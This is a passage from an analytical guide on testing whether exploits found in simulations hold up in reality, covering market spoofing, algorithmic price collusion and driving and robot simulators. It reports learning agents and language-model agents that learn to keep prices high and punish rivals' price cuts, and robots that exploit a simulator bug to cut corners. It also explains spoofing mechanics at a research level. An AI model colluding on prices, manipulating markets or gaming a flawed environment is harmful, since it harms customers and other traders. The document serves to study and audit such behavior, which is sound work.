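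But the agent buys quickly and sells slowly, the reverse of the trick in the first example. This should work against it, because under a daily square-root rule, selling the same shares over five times as many days pushes the price down √5, or about 2.2, times as far. Something else must offset this. It may be the pull toward the base value, which supports the price at no cost to anyone while the agent sells. Impact from simultaneous buying and selling is a less likely explanation, because the agent earned slightly more without it.

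The exploit therefore looks more like a simulator artifact than a real vulnerability. Two new searches could test this inference, one with linear impact of similar strength and one without the pull toward the base value.

### An agent that learns from a small sample

Tsaknaki and colleagues proved that their market allows dynamic arbitrage, then asked whether an agent could find it from limited data. Permanent impact in their model grows with trading speed to the power δ = 0.1. The agent also pays a cost that rises with the square of its speed, but no spread. According to Lee's analysis, the quadratic cost alone cannot prevent the arbitrage.

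The agent trained on 500 simulated round trips of 21 steps each and learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last one. The researchers compared it with two plans calculated from the true price rule, and with a method that was given the form of the rule but had to estimate its parameters from 5,000 simulated metaorders. They tested the strategies 1,000 times at each of three levels of volatility. The table gives average profits in ten-thousandths of the model's unit of money. A p-value is the probability of an average at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true average profit were zero.

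| Volatility | Learning agent | Best plan with two speeds, rule known | Plan from a numerical optimizer, rule known | Rule estimated from 5,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 11 (p = 0.40) | 32 (p = 0.48) | 48 (p = 0.58) | −4,082 |
| 0.0030 | 5 (p = 0.01) | 14 (p = 0.07) | 25 (p = 0.11) | 1 |
| 0.0020 | 5 (p = 0.001) | 13 (p = 0.01) | 23 (p = 0.02) | 13 |

The first volatility level is the realistic one. Tsaknaki and colleagues calculated it from Microsoft's share price in April 2018 and set the strength of price impact to match data on real metaorders. No method made a statistically significant profit at that level, even when given the full price rule.

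At medium volatility, only the learning agent's profit is clearly significant. Tsaknaki and colleagues also describe the two-speed plan's profit as significant, but its p-value of 0.07 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. They call the profit of the method that used 5,000 orders significant too, but that profit differed significantly from zero in only 5% of the repeated experiments, about what chance would produce. This market had the same price impact as the realistic, calibrated one but much smaller random price movements, so its impact relative to those movements was 5.6 times as strong.

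Realistic volatility makes the expected profit harder to detect but doesn't reduce it. At that volatility, the agent's results had a standard deviation of 0.0434 per round trip. If the true average profit is about 0.0005, as at lower volatility levels, distinguishing it from zero would take roughly 30,000 round trips. A real trader would face the same problem and take large losses along the way.

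The expected profit also depends heavily on the assumed exponent. With an exponent of 0.1, an order ten times as large moves the price about 1.26 times as far, compared with 3.2 times under a square root. Curato and colleagues cite measurements of single trades with exponents of 0.5 for small trades and 0.2 for large ones, so 0.1 is lower than even the large-trade figure.

The formula that Tsaknaki and colleagues derive shows how much this matters. If the agent buys α shares in each of 20 steps and sells them all in the last, its expected profit is

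0.021 α^(1+δ) − 0.126 α².

With δ = 0.1, the largest possible value is about 0.0005. With δ = 0.5 and everything else unchanged, it is about 0.00001, a fiftieth as much. With δ = 1, the strategy always loses money.

There may not be enough data to determine the exponent. When Tsaknaki and colleagues estimated it from 500 simulated orders at realistic volatility, they got 0.99, although the true value was 0.1. With 5,000 orders they got 0.26 and a standard error of 0.61, which is too imprecise to tell whether a profitable loophole exists.

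It is also unclear how much the agent learned about the price rule. Its reward at each step was S·v − κ·v², where S is the price, v is the number of shares it buys and κ sets the cost of trading fast, so money spent on shares counted as a gain. When the researchers reversed the sign of the first term, the agent sold first and bought the shares back at the end. This shows that the reward determined the direction of trade. It does not show that the profit was false, because both directions are equally profitable in this market.

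The reward may also explain the shape of the strategy. An agent that gains from every purchase has a reason to keep buying until the last step, when the rules force it to sell everything. This produces the same pattern of slow purchases and a fast sale that a concave price rule makes profitable. All of the training runs used an exponent of 0.1, so they cannot separate the two explanations. A training run with linear impact could separate them, because every round trip would then lose money at these parameter values. If the agent still bought for 20 steps, the reward would explain its behavior better than the price rule.

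## Check whether the simulated victims and rivals behave like real ones

If an exploit still makes money after the analyst repairs the price rule, the next step is to check whether real traders would react as the exploit requires, and whether they would keep doing so after losing money.

### Trend followers who never learn

The manipulation that Mizuta's evolutionary search found depends on trend followers. The agent buys shares early and the price rises. It then almost stops buying, but the price keeps rising because the other 900 traders now expect it to, and the agent sells to them. Each of these traders forecasts the return on the share as

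r = [w₁ log(V/P) + w₂ log(P/P_past) + w₃ε] / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃),

where V is the share's underlying value, P is its price, P_past is an earlier price and ε is random noise. The first term predicts a return to the underlying value, and the second predicts that the recent trend will continue.

Mizuta drew w₁ and w₃ at random between 0 and 1, but drew w₂, the weight on the trend, between 0 and 100. A trader with average weights therefore puts 98% of the total weight on the trend. If the price has just risen by 1% and is now 1% above the underlying value, this trader expects it to rise by almost another 1%. The weights never change, and each trader gets only about 11 turns in a run, which leaves little time to learn from a loss. The simulated market's heavy tails and volatility clustering are no evidence that real investors follow trends so strongly.

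The agent also had an advantage over real traders because it could replay the same market. Its strategy was a fixed list of 800 actions, and the search for it used 15 million simulated runs with the same traders and the same random draws. The winning list may therefore depend on chance events that nobody could have predicted.

Mizuta ran the search once and argues that one success is enough to show that a program can discover manipulation its builder never intended. One success does show that this is possible, but to learn whether the exploit threatens a real market, an analyst would have to try the list with new random draws and then, as in any one-factor rerun, repeat the search with a lower limit on w₂. If manipulation stops being profitable below some limit, the analyst knows how much trend following to look for in real trading records.

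### Spoofing needs traders who read the order book

*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) simulates markets with two kinds of traders. Zero-intelligence traders ignore the order book, while the others use recent orders in it to estimate the chance that a bid at each price will succeed, then choose the bid with the highest expected gain.

Suppose a trader remembers six orders as evidence that a bid of 99 would succeed and four as evidence that it would fail. The trader estimates the chance of success as 6/10, or 60%. A spoofer then places a fake order to buy 200 shares at 99. As the order waits, the trader comes to count it as 200 failed bids, and the estimate falls to 6/210, or about 3%. The trader therefore bids higher, and the price rises.

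Wang and colleagues compared paired runs with and without fake orders. In markets with 28 traders, the readers together lost an average of 184 units of value, while the zero-intelligence traders gained 19 because they could sell at higher prices. The losses exceed the gains because these traders value the share differently, so a misleading price can prevent trades that would have benefited both sides, and this harm doesn't show up if you count only cash profits.

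They also measured how much the manipulator earned by buying a share when one was cheap, placing fake orders to raise the price, and then selling. They compared this profit with the profit from the same trading without the fake orders.

| Market | Profit with fake orders | Profit without them | Added by spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 traders | 206.1 | 201.8 | 4.3 |
| 65 traders | 50.5 | 46.3 | 4.2 |

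Spoofing increased profit in every setting, but in the smaller market it accounted for only 2% of the total. The rest came from buying low and selling high in a market whose price tends to return to an average. An analyst who looked only at the total profit of 206.1 would have greatly overestimated how much the fake orders contributed.

The effect also depends on liquidity, or how easily people can trade without moving the price. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues added a market maker to a similar simulation and varied how closely its offers clustered around the share's estimated value. Spoofing was much less profitable in the liquid markets, because the market maker's sell orders undercut the spoofer's own and gave traders who read the order book evidence that low bids could succeed. The spoofer did best by asking for 10 ticks more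 than the estimated value in the most liquid market, but could ask for 140 more in the least liquid one.

Gu and colleagues compared markets with and without the spoofer, but they didn't compare the spoofer's profit with and without its fake orders, so some of that profit may have come from ordinary selling at a good price. They also fixed the number of traders who read the order book at 12 out of 24, so no trader could stop reading it after losing money.

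### Let the victims adapt and measure what is left

Wang and colleagues let the simulated victims choose how to trade. They simulated hundreds of combinations of 11 trading strategies, seven that ignore the order book and four that read it. They then looked for equilibria, which are mixtures of strategies in which no trader would gain by switching to another of the 11. With a spoofer present, fewer traders chose to read the book, but in most settings some still did, because they gained more from the information than they lost to the spoofer. So the exploit does not depend on victims being unable to change strategy.

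Wang and colleagues then gave traders who read the order book a better defense, which was to ignore one of its price levels. Spoofers usually place fake orders just behind the best bid, where other traders will notice them but are unlikely to accept them. Ignoring the second-best level kept the price close to where it would have been without fake orders when a spoofer used that level, and cost the traders almost nothing when there was no spoofer.

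A spoofer can respond by moving its fake orders further back. In the middle one of three market settings, the spoofer earned 295 without fake orders, 356 with them just behind the best bid, and 312 with them just behind the second-best bid. Moving them back cut the gain from spoofing from 61 to 17, and the remaining gain was not statistically significant. When all traders could choose whether to ignore a price level, spoofing no longer significantly reduced their total gains.

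The same procedure works for other exploits. The analyst first measures how much the harmful part of the strategy adds to its profit when the victims' behavior is fixed. The victims then choose again from a list that includes plausible defenses, and the optimizer searches for the best exploit against their new behavior. These two steps repeat until neither side can do better. The profit that the harmful part still adds is a better guide to lasting danger than the original score.

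With real victims, the result will often fall between these two. They may not know that anyone is manipulating them and may take months to change a trading program. An exploit that earns €10,000 a day for 60 trading days takes €600,000 from other people, even if it earns nothing afterward. But real traders may also find a defense that is not on the analyst's list.

### Would an algorithm learn to spoof on Nasdaq?

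Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, used data on real traders' reactions. They describe the balance of the order book as

ω = (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a),

where V_b is the number of shares that people want to buy at the best bid and V_a is the number on offer at the best selling price. They call the book buy-heavy if ω is above 1/3 and sell-heavy if it is below −1/3. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, a sell order for Cisco shares at the best price had a 17.7% chance of trading within five seconds when the book was buy-heavy, but only 6.7% when it was sell-heavy. Someone who wants to sell can therefore gain by making the book look buy-heavy.

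Their model has a market maker whose algorithm can place a small or large limit order, trade immediately or do nothing. Spoofing takes a sequence of actions, in which the algorithm places a large buy order, cancels it and then places a sell order, or does the reverse. At each step, the algorithm's reward is its change in wealth minus αq², where q is the number of shares it holds and α measures how much its owner dislikes holding them.

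Cartea and colleagues prove that spoofing is part of the best strategy for some values of α if the chances of trading meet certain conditions. The main conditions are that sell orders trade more easily than buy orders when the book is buy-heavy, and the reverse when it is sell-heavy. Both held for all six stocks they list, whether the algorithm acted every five seconds, every second or every half-second. The result applies to any algorithm that finds the best strategy, but the algorithm would never spoof if its owner strongly disliked holding shares.

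The weak point is inferring how traders react to fake imbalances from how they react to real ones. The data show how traders behave when the order book is tilted, usually because many people want to buy or sell. The main model assumes that a large fake order always tilts the book and that others then react as usual. When Cartea and colleagues allowed the fake order to sometimes fail to tilt the book, the conditions still held for most of the stocks if it failed 20% to 50% of the time. For Cisco and Intel, they held only if it failed less than about 4% to 20% of the time, depending on how often the algorithm acted. The model also leaves out victims who learn to distrust large orders.

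Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, estimated how often the opportunity to spoof arises. They trained a neural network to predict price movements from the orders on cryptocurrency exchanges, and used it to calculate what a spoofer could expect to gain. They found that 31% of the large orders from 4 to 7 December 2024 could have spoofed the market, whether or not the people who placed them intended to. This suggests that the conditions for spoofing are common on those exchanges, if traders react to fake orders as they do to real ones.

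### Do the rivals punish each other?

Some exploits work only if rivals cooperate. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that simple pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating. The algorithms used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of the reward it expects from each action in each situation and updates the table after every attempt. They also learned to cut their prices after a rival did. This response matters because a cartel, in which competitors share monopoly profits, lasts only if cheating is unprofitable. If nobody responds when one firm undercuts the others, that firm wins customers and has every reason to do it again.

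Other economists traced the high prices to flaws in how the programs learn. A program may settle on a high price because it stopped trying lower ones too early, not because rivals would retaliate if it cut its price. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin also found that Q-learning programs start price wars after a rival raises its price. These price wars are hard to explain as punishment for cheating, since a cheating rival would lower its price.

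In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) built an audit to tell these explanations apart. They applied it to Q-learning programs and to agents based on large language models, in two simulated markets. In the first, two firms set prices. In the second, traders who know what an asset is worth place orders, and a market maker who sees only the total of all orders sets the price. Large orders move that price against the traders, so a cartel of traders would place smaller orders. The audit has four parts.

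Tran and Yu copy a running market, including every agent's memory and all future random draws. In the copy, they force one agent to deviate for one period, then compare its rival's behavior in the two versions. Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63 in the copy. If the rival also drops to 1.63 in the next period, it has matched the whole cut, a response of 1 per unit. Even without a cartel, a firm maximizing only its current profit would match about 0.3 to 0.4 of the cut, so Tran and Yu look for a larger response and check whether the cut lost money.

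A placebo is an agent that cannot be colluding, such as a trader with no rival or a program that optimizes only for the current period. If placebos produce the same result, punishment is not needed to explain it.

Multiplying all costs and prices by ten should not affect how competitive a market is. One small language model, trained against copies of itself, charged its cost plus 0.50, close to the competitive markup of 0.47. When Tran and Yu changed the currency unit, the competitive markup became 4.73, but the model still added 0.50 because it had learned a fixed markup rather than a pricing strategy.

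The trading market has a similar test. Let s be the amount of random trading by others, which makes the market deeper, and suppose that two traders each order b times the asset's value whatever s is. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, their result is

Δ = 4(1 − √2 · b/s).

With b = 0.88, Δ is about −6 when s is 0.5 and 1.5 when s is 2, so the same rule looks highly competitive in the first market and more restrained than a cartel in the second. Two traders run by the language model Qwen3-8B scored −5.10 and 1.37 in these markets, close to the fixed rule's values.

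Tran and Yu also tested agents that they had told to punish, to check that the audit would detect them. It detected them when the agents could see each other's orders, but found no significant response when they could see only the total, even though they were still told to punish. Real traders often can't tell who placed an order either, so a negative result in such a market is weak evidence against punishment.

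| Agents | Response to a forced deviation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, pricing | Cut prices by 1.3 times the deviator's cut, which made cheating unprofitable | They punish |
| Q-learning, trading | None, and cheating paid | A learning bias |
| Q-learning, trading with little noise | Some, but cheating still paid | Too weak to enforce a cartel |
| Prompted language models, trading | No more than chance would produce | Mostly fixed rules |
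| Prompted language models, pricing | Only GPT-5.2, one of nine tested, clearly punished | Mostly fixed rules |

The Q-learning traders show why the audit is needed. They restrained their trading enough to close 86% of the gap between competition and a cartel. But a program that ignored the future, and so could not be deterred by punishment, showed even more restraint. The cause is a bias that Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji had identified. A large order sometimes loses money through bad luck. The program then lowers its estimate of that order's value and stops placing it, so the estimate is never corrected, even though the order is good on average. The restraint disappeared when Tran and Yu updated the estimates for all possible orders after each period, including those the program had not placed.

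Calvano's result held up better, since undercutting a Q-learning firm did lose money. Tran and Yu also confirmed that these firms cut their prices after a rival raises its own. The firms seem to react to any departure from the usual price, but that is enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

Small language models trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high. When paired with copies of themselves, however, they did not respond to a price cut, so cheating was profitable. Other models, trained against a rival that often cheated, learned to copy its price. Pairs of these models could charge the same high prices and earn almost the same profits as the first group, but in four of nine training runs they also made a 10% price cut unprofitable. Nobody could have distinguished the two groups by their usual prices.

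The agents' written reasoning was also a poor guide to their behavior. Several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. When Qwen3-8B traders could send messages, about 80% of them proposed acting together, yet none responded when a partner stopped cooperating.

The audit has limits besides hidden orders. It forces a deviation for only one period, so it could miss an agent that punishes only repeated cheating. It also can't be run on a live exchange, because it requires a market that somebody can copy.

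### High prices hurt customers even without a cartel

A strategy can still do harm after a verdict of "no punishment". Two Qwen3-8B firms in the audit charged more than a monopolist would and earned less than competitive firms. Their customers overpaid even though the firms were not running a cartel or even helping themselves. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that high prices hurt consumers however they arise, so regulators should measure prices.

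The process still affects whether the harm will last and how to stop it. If high prices come from a learning bias, a firm with a better algorithm can undercut the others and keep the profit. The harm then depends on every competitor having the same flaw, and correcting the algorithm may be enough to stop it. If rivals punish price cuts, a new competitor has less reason to lower its prices.

Keppo and colleagues tested how much algorithmic price increases depend on the rivals being alike. Two patient agents built on the language model DeepSeek-R1 charged 22% more than the competitive price. The increase fell to 10% when one agent pursued only short-term gains, and to 7% when one had less data on its rival's prices. When a DeepSeek-R1 agent competed against a Q-learning program, the increase was between 2% and 8%. Field evidence on fuel prices also suggests that whether all local competitors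 use pricing algorithms affects prices.

Not every difference helped customers. A large and a small version of the model together charged 21% more than the competitive price, with the large one leading and the small one following. Adding a third identical agent raised prices to 36% above the competitive level, but with five agents they were 3% above it. An exploit that has worked only among identical agents therefore needs testing against the mix of competitors in the real market.

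It is less clear who would be hurt in the trading market. Tran and Yu fixed the market maker's price rule in their main runs, so a successful cartel would have taken its extra profit from the market maker. Real market makers can change their prices and pass such losses on to other investors.

### Language models as stand-ins for human traders

The audit gives reasons to be careful about using language models to represent people. An analyst might use them to replace simple programmed traders, which are often unrealistic, because language models can read news, explain their decisions and change their minds.

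Models that answered without first reasoning step by step barely adjusted their orders to the depth of the market. When depth doubles, a lone trader's order should double, but theirs rose by between 2% and 27%. Telling two of the models how the market maker set prices hardly helped. An exploit that depends on victims trading too much in a thin market could therefore work against these models but fail against people who watch their trading costs.

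The wording of the prompt also changed how the models behaved. In a thin market, a lone Qwen3-8B trader ordered 0.66 times the asset's value with the original prompt and 1.32 times with a shorter prompt containing the same information. Telling it that other traders might be informed made it trade more, but actually adding an informed rival made little difference. Small models trained to set prices often copied a number that Tran and Yu had added to the prompt as a "reference price". A scheme that works by planting a misleading number might fool such models much more easily than it would fool a person.

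Using more capable models does not solve the problem. GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly as competitive equilibrium theory prescribes, both alone and with rivals. This makes it a useful benchmark, but human traders may be less consistent. Tran and Yu did not compare the models with human traders, so we cannot tell from their results which model would be the best substitute.

An analyst who uses language models as victims should try several models and several wordings of the same instructions, and compare the models' orders with records of human trading in similar conditions. If the exploit works with only one prompt, its success probably depends on that prompt. Language models are more convincing substitutes when the real counterparties are also language models, which firms are beginning to use for pricing and trading. In that case, the analyst should test the model and instructions that the firm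 uses.

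## Try the exploit in other simulators and on the real system

If an exploit depends on an error in one simulator, it should stop working in a simulator without that error. Trying it in a second simulator is an easy test, and can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to look for in the first. Where it is safe and lawful, a trial on the real system gives stronger evidence. Such trials are usually unsafe or unlawful in finance, so most of what we know about how often simulated results hold up in reality comes from cars, robots and language models.

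### Search in two simulators at once

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) present MultiSim, a program that looks for roads on which an automated car leaves its lane. They used three driving simulators (Udacity, Donkey and BeamNG) and three neural networks that steer the car. The simulators often gave conflicting results. On one road with three bends, the same network kept the car in its lane in Udacity but not in Donkey or BeamNG.

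MultiSim describes each road by the angles and lengths of its segments, drives it in two simulators, and records how far the car strays from the middle of the lane in each. An evolutionary search then favors roads that send the car far off course, by similar distances, in both simulators and that differ from roads it has already tried. Afterwards, the researchers drove a sample of the failing roads five times each in a third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if the car left its lane every time.

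On average, 70% of the failures from this joint search were valid. An older method, which searches each simulator separately and merges the results, reached 65%. With a single simulator, the figure was 47%.

The last comparison is not quite fair, because a failure found in a single simulator had to recur in both of the others, while a failure found in a pair had to recur only in the third. If each extra simulator confirmed 70% of failures independently, two would both confirm only 49%, so the harder test alone could explain most of the difference. The results behind the averages also varied widely. Searching BeamNG and Donkey together gave 99% valid failures for one steering network and 25% for another. For one network, searching Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair, but also many more invalid ones. The main benefit of a joint search may be that it leaves fewer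 invalid failures to check.

As a control, Sorokin and colleagues drove 16 ordinary roads ten times with every network in every simulator before searching for failures, and no car left its lane. The later failures therefore did not come from a network that simply could not drive in one of the simulators. An analyst who moves an exploit to a second market simulator should likewise check that ordinary strategies give sensible results there.

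### Simulators can agree and still be wrong

Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators is a true defect of the steering network, but they did not test this with a real car. Simulators can also produce the same failure because they share a mistake. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body, while BeamNG lets the car's parts bend. If treating the car as rigid causes a failure in Udacity, the same failure may well occur in Donkey.

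*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) describes a mistake of this kind that several simulators shared. In the simulator Habitat, a robot that drove into a wall slid along it, and robots learned to use this to cut corners. A real robot stops when it hits a wall. Four other simulators, MINOS, DeepMind Lab, Gibson and AI2-THOR, allowed the same sliding, so testing the shortcut in any of them would probably not have exposed the mistake.

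Suppose an exploit has a one-in-eight chance of being real, like the top-ranked strategy in the earlier example with 1,000 worthless ones, and a second simulator reproduces 90% of real exploits. If the second simulator does not share the first one's error, it also reproduces 10% of artifacts, and a success there raises the chance that the exploit is real to 56%. If it does share the error, it also reproduces 90% of artifacts, and a success leaves the chance at one in eight. If we think these two cases are equally likely, a success raises the chance to only about 20%.

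The best second simulator is therefore one that handles the suspect component differently. If the analyst suspects a price formula, they should test the exploit in a simulator that matches orders in an order book. If they suspect programmed trend followers, they should use one whose traders come from another source, such as records of real orders. A simulator with no trend followers would be no use, because the exploit would be bound to fail there.

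A simulator's overall realism matters less than its realism in the component under suspicion. Testers at several companies, interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), said that a simulator may be good enough for testing how a car plans its route but unsuitable for testing its cameras.

The exploit may also need rescaling. Suppose it moves the price by 2% in the first simulator, and the same orders move it by 0.2% in the second. If the exploit then fails, the orders may have been too small. To move the price by 2% again, the agent would need ten times as many shares under linear impact and a hundred times as many under the square-root law. Comparing that number of shares with real trading volumes can show whether anyone could trade that much.

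### Vary the parameters

An analyst with only one simulator can create many versions of it by drawing its parameters at random. Muratore and colleagues did this to train a robot's control program, but the same method can test a finished strategy. *ROBOGATE* (2026) varies friction, mass and the appearance of objects to map where a robot's control program fails, and chooses its trials adaptively to explore the boundary between success and failure.

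A map of this kind can show which conditions an exploit needs. Suppose an analyst runs a manipulation in 1,000 versions of a simulated market, and it makes money in 300 of them, nearly all of which have fewer than 5,000 shares on offer near the best price. The exploit is then at most a conditional vulnerability, and the analyst can look up how often the real order book is that thin. The 30% success rate means little on its own, because it depends on the range of market conditions the analyst chose. If the analyst had given half of the versions very thin order books, the exploit would have worked more often.

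But varying the friction, however widely, would not have exposed the sliding robots if every version of the simulator let them slide. Badly chosen randomness can also make a simulator's predictions worse. Kadian and colleagues simulated the small errors in a robot's movements with a model that other researchers had built from measurements of a real robot. Their simulator predicted real performance best with these errors switched off, which suggests that the model was wrong for their robot.

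In *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, Khor and Weng (2025) studied walking programs for humanoid robots. They report that wider variation, a closer match to reality and deliberately hostile test conditions all failed to guarantee good performance on the real robot.

### A car and a hesitating pedestrian

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a detailed virtual copy of a California test track for *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, an early benchmark for real trials. They simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crosses, stops and then walks on, varying when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping, and how long the stop lasted. In about 2% of 1,294 simulated runs, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which they counted as unsafe.

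They then repeated seven of the simulated cases on the track with a real car and a dummy on a moving platform.

| Simulated result | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| Unsafe | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| Narrowly safe | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| Narrowly safe | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
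| Narrowly safe | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| Clearly safe | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| Clearly safe | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

The two unsafe cases led to five unsafe runs out of eight, a transfer rate of 62.5%. In one of the five, the car braked, crept forward several times while the dummy stood still, and hit it.

With so few runs, the transfer rate is very uncertain. The exact 95% confidence interval for five out of eight runs is 24% to 91%, and even that is too narrow, because it treats the runs as independent although they came from only two cases. The rate also excludes a second group of unsafe simulated cases, in which the pedestrian started late, because the researchers' equipment could not reproduce them easily.

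The simulation was still informative. Only one of the 15 runs it predicted to be safe turned out unsafe. If its predictions had been unrelated to the outcomes, a split at least this uneven would have happened less than 1% of the time.

It was much better at separating safe cases from unsafe ones than at predicting distances. The case with a simulated distance of 4.78 metres produced distances from 3.40 to 14.38 metres on the track. Some of this spread arose because the platform could not start automatically after a set delay, so a person watched a countdown and started it by hand.

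Fremont and colleagues also looked for the cause of each unsafe run. In four of the six, the driving software kept switching between giving way to the pedestrian and overtaking. The same software drove the simulated car, which may explain why these failures transferred. In the collision, the car had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

### Make one part of the test real

A trial can combine simulated and real parts. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the same tests with a small model car at four levels of realism. The first level was pure simulation. At the second, the physical car drove around a room while its software received only simulated sensor data. At the third, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects added, such as an obstacle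 drawn into the camera image. The fourth level was entirely real.

The table gives the number of runs in which the car left the road or hit something.

| Driving software and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-based, difficult course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Depth sensor, difficult course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
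| Camera-based, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulation made the camera-based software look dangerous on a course that it drove safely in reality, and safe in a room where it always failed in reality. Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as real-world tests in every case, though the numbers are small.

Comparing the four levels also helps to locate the error, because they differ in known ways. The simulated car moved quite differently from the real one. In a test of straight driving, for example, it went 30% too far. But using the real car with simulated sensor data did not help the camera-based software at all. When the researchers gave the software with the depth sensor the true positions of the obstacles, all eight simulated runs and all eight real runs succeeded. The real failures had come from the sensor data, and the simulation had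 missed them because its data were too clean.

This is the physical counterpart of changing one simulator component at a time, and it can show which inaccuracy changed the result. Most research on automated driving tests measures less than that. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies, of which only 61 report more than one kind of measurement, such as sensor accuracy together with crashes.

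A market exploit is hard to test this way because the part that most needs to be real is usually the other traders. The closest option is a laboratory market, where volunteers trade an invented share for small sums and the agent tries its strategy on them with their consent. This could show whether people react to fake orders at all, although volunteers may be easier to fool than professional traders.

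### Robots that slid along walls

Researchers can also test many strategies and check whether a simulator ranks them correctly. Kadian and colleagues scanned a room, imported it into the simulator Habitat, and had nine navigation programs drive the same routes there and on a real robot, with 405 runs in each. They calculated the correlation between the simulated and real scores. A correlation of 1 means the real scores rise exactly in line with the simulated ones, and 0 means the simulated scores don't help predict the real ones.

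The correlation for the share of routes completed was only 0.18. Nearly every program completed almost all its routes in the simulator, but their results on the real robot varied widely. Sliding was one reason. A second score rewards short routes. To calculate it, Habitat measured each slide as a straight line from start to finish, even if that line passed through a wall, so some robots appeared to take routes shorter than the shortest possible one.

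The researchers then tried the simulator with and without sliding, and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The version with no sliding and no random error gave the best predictions.

| Comparison with the real robot | Original simulator | Best version |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, routes completed | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation, score that rewards short routes | 0.603 | 0.875 |
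| Pairs of programs in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

These improvements are probably slightly overstated. The researchers chose the best of 22 versions using the same nine programs for which they report the result, so the optimizer's curse applies to the simulator itself. With only nine programs, a correlation of 0.844 also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 0.41 to 0.97 by the usual approximation. A test with new programs would show how much of the gain is real.

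A strategy can profit from a simulator error without depending on it completely. For example, a program that used only a color camera and trained with sliding allowed scored 0.80 for short routes in the original simulator and 0.61 on the real robot. The two camera-only programs trained without sliding scored 0.33 and 0.44 on the real robot, but they had also trained with random movement errors, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

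### How well newer simulators predict reality

Later studies confirm that simulation predicts real performance much better when the simulated tests match the real ones. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), the correlation between performance in simulation and on real robots was −0.475 for a general set of simulated tasks, so programs that did better in simulation tended to do worse in reality. The correlation rose to 0.895 when the researchers built simulated versions of the real tasks.

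Good simulators now match real results even more closely on simple tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between simulated results and those of 752 real attempts to pick up objects. The evidence is weaker for opening and closing things, which had fewer real trials. *X2Real* (2026) also found a correlation of 0.96 for general handling of objects, but 0.74 across all its tasks.

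A particular exploit can fail in reality even when the correlation is high. If every strategy earned €100 less in reality than in simulation, the correlation would be 1, but an exploit that made €80 in simulation would lose €20. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern with robot arms. Its simulator was good for comparing control programs, but each program succeeded more often in simulation than in reality, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Across paired attempts at the same task, the robot succeeded only in simulation in 57 cases and only in reality in 10. One program put an object in a bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot easily knocked it out of place.

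The transfer rate, the share of simulated successes that also work in reality, is more useful for judging an exploit. Measuring it requires matching each simulated success with a real attempt at the same task. In *Agentic RSR* (2026), a robot completed 10 of 18 tasks in simulation, and 8 of those 10 also worked in reality, a transfer rate of 80% (95% confidence interval 44% to 97%).

The ratio of real to simulated success rates can differ from the transfer rate because it doesn't show whether the same tasks succeeded in both settings. An older method in that study completed seven tasks in simulation and five in reality, a ratio of 71%. The transfer rate was also 71% if those five were among the seven, but zero if they were five other tasks.

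Success in a second test can still mislead if it happens for a different reason. *X2Real* describes a robot that put a spoon in a bowl in 80% of simulated attempts and 100% of real ones, but in different ways. An analyst should therefore check that an exploit makes money by the same steps in both markets, since different steps may mean a different exploit.

Most of these results concern robots doing useful work, and harmful behavior may transfer differently. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots spill, tip or hit things while doing household tasks. Between 6% and 21% of successful simulated runs broke a safety rule, so success and safety need separate tests. Safety results on a real robot arm only partly agreed with the simulated ones, and the paper calls simulation a useful but imperfect guide to real safety problems.

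*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) comes closest to a search for exploits. Its optimizer makes small changes to an object's shape until a robot can no longer grasp or insert it. Tests on real robots, with one program for grasping and one for insertion, confirmed that these shapes also caused trouble outside the simulator. So an optimizer can find real weaknesses, even though it also tends to find simulator errors.

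### Forecast how a language model will behave

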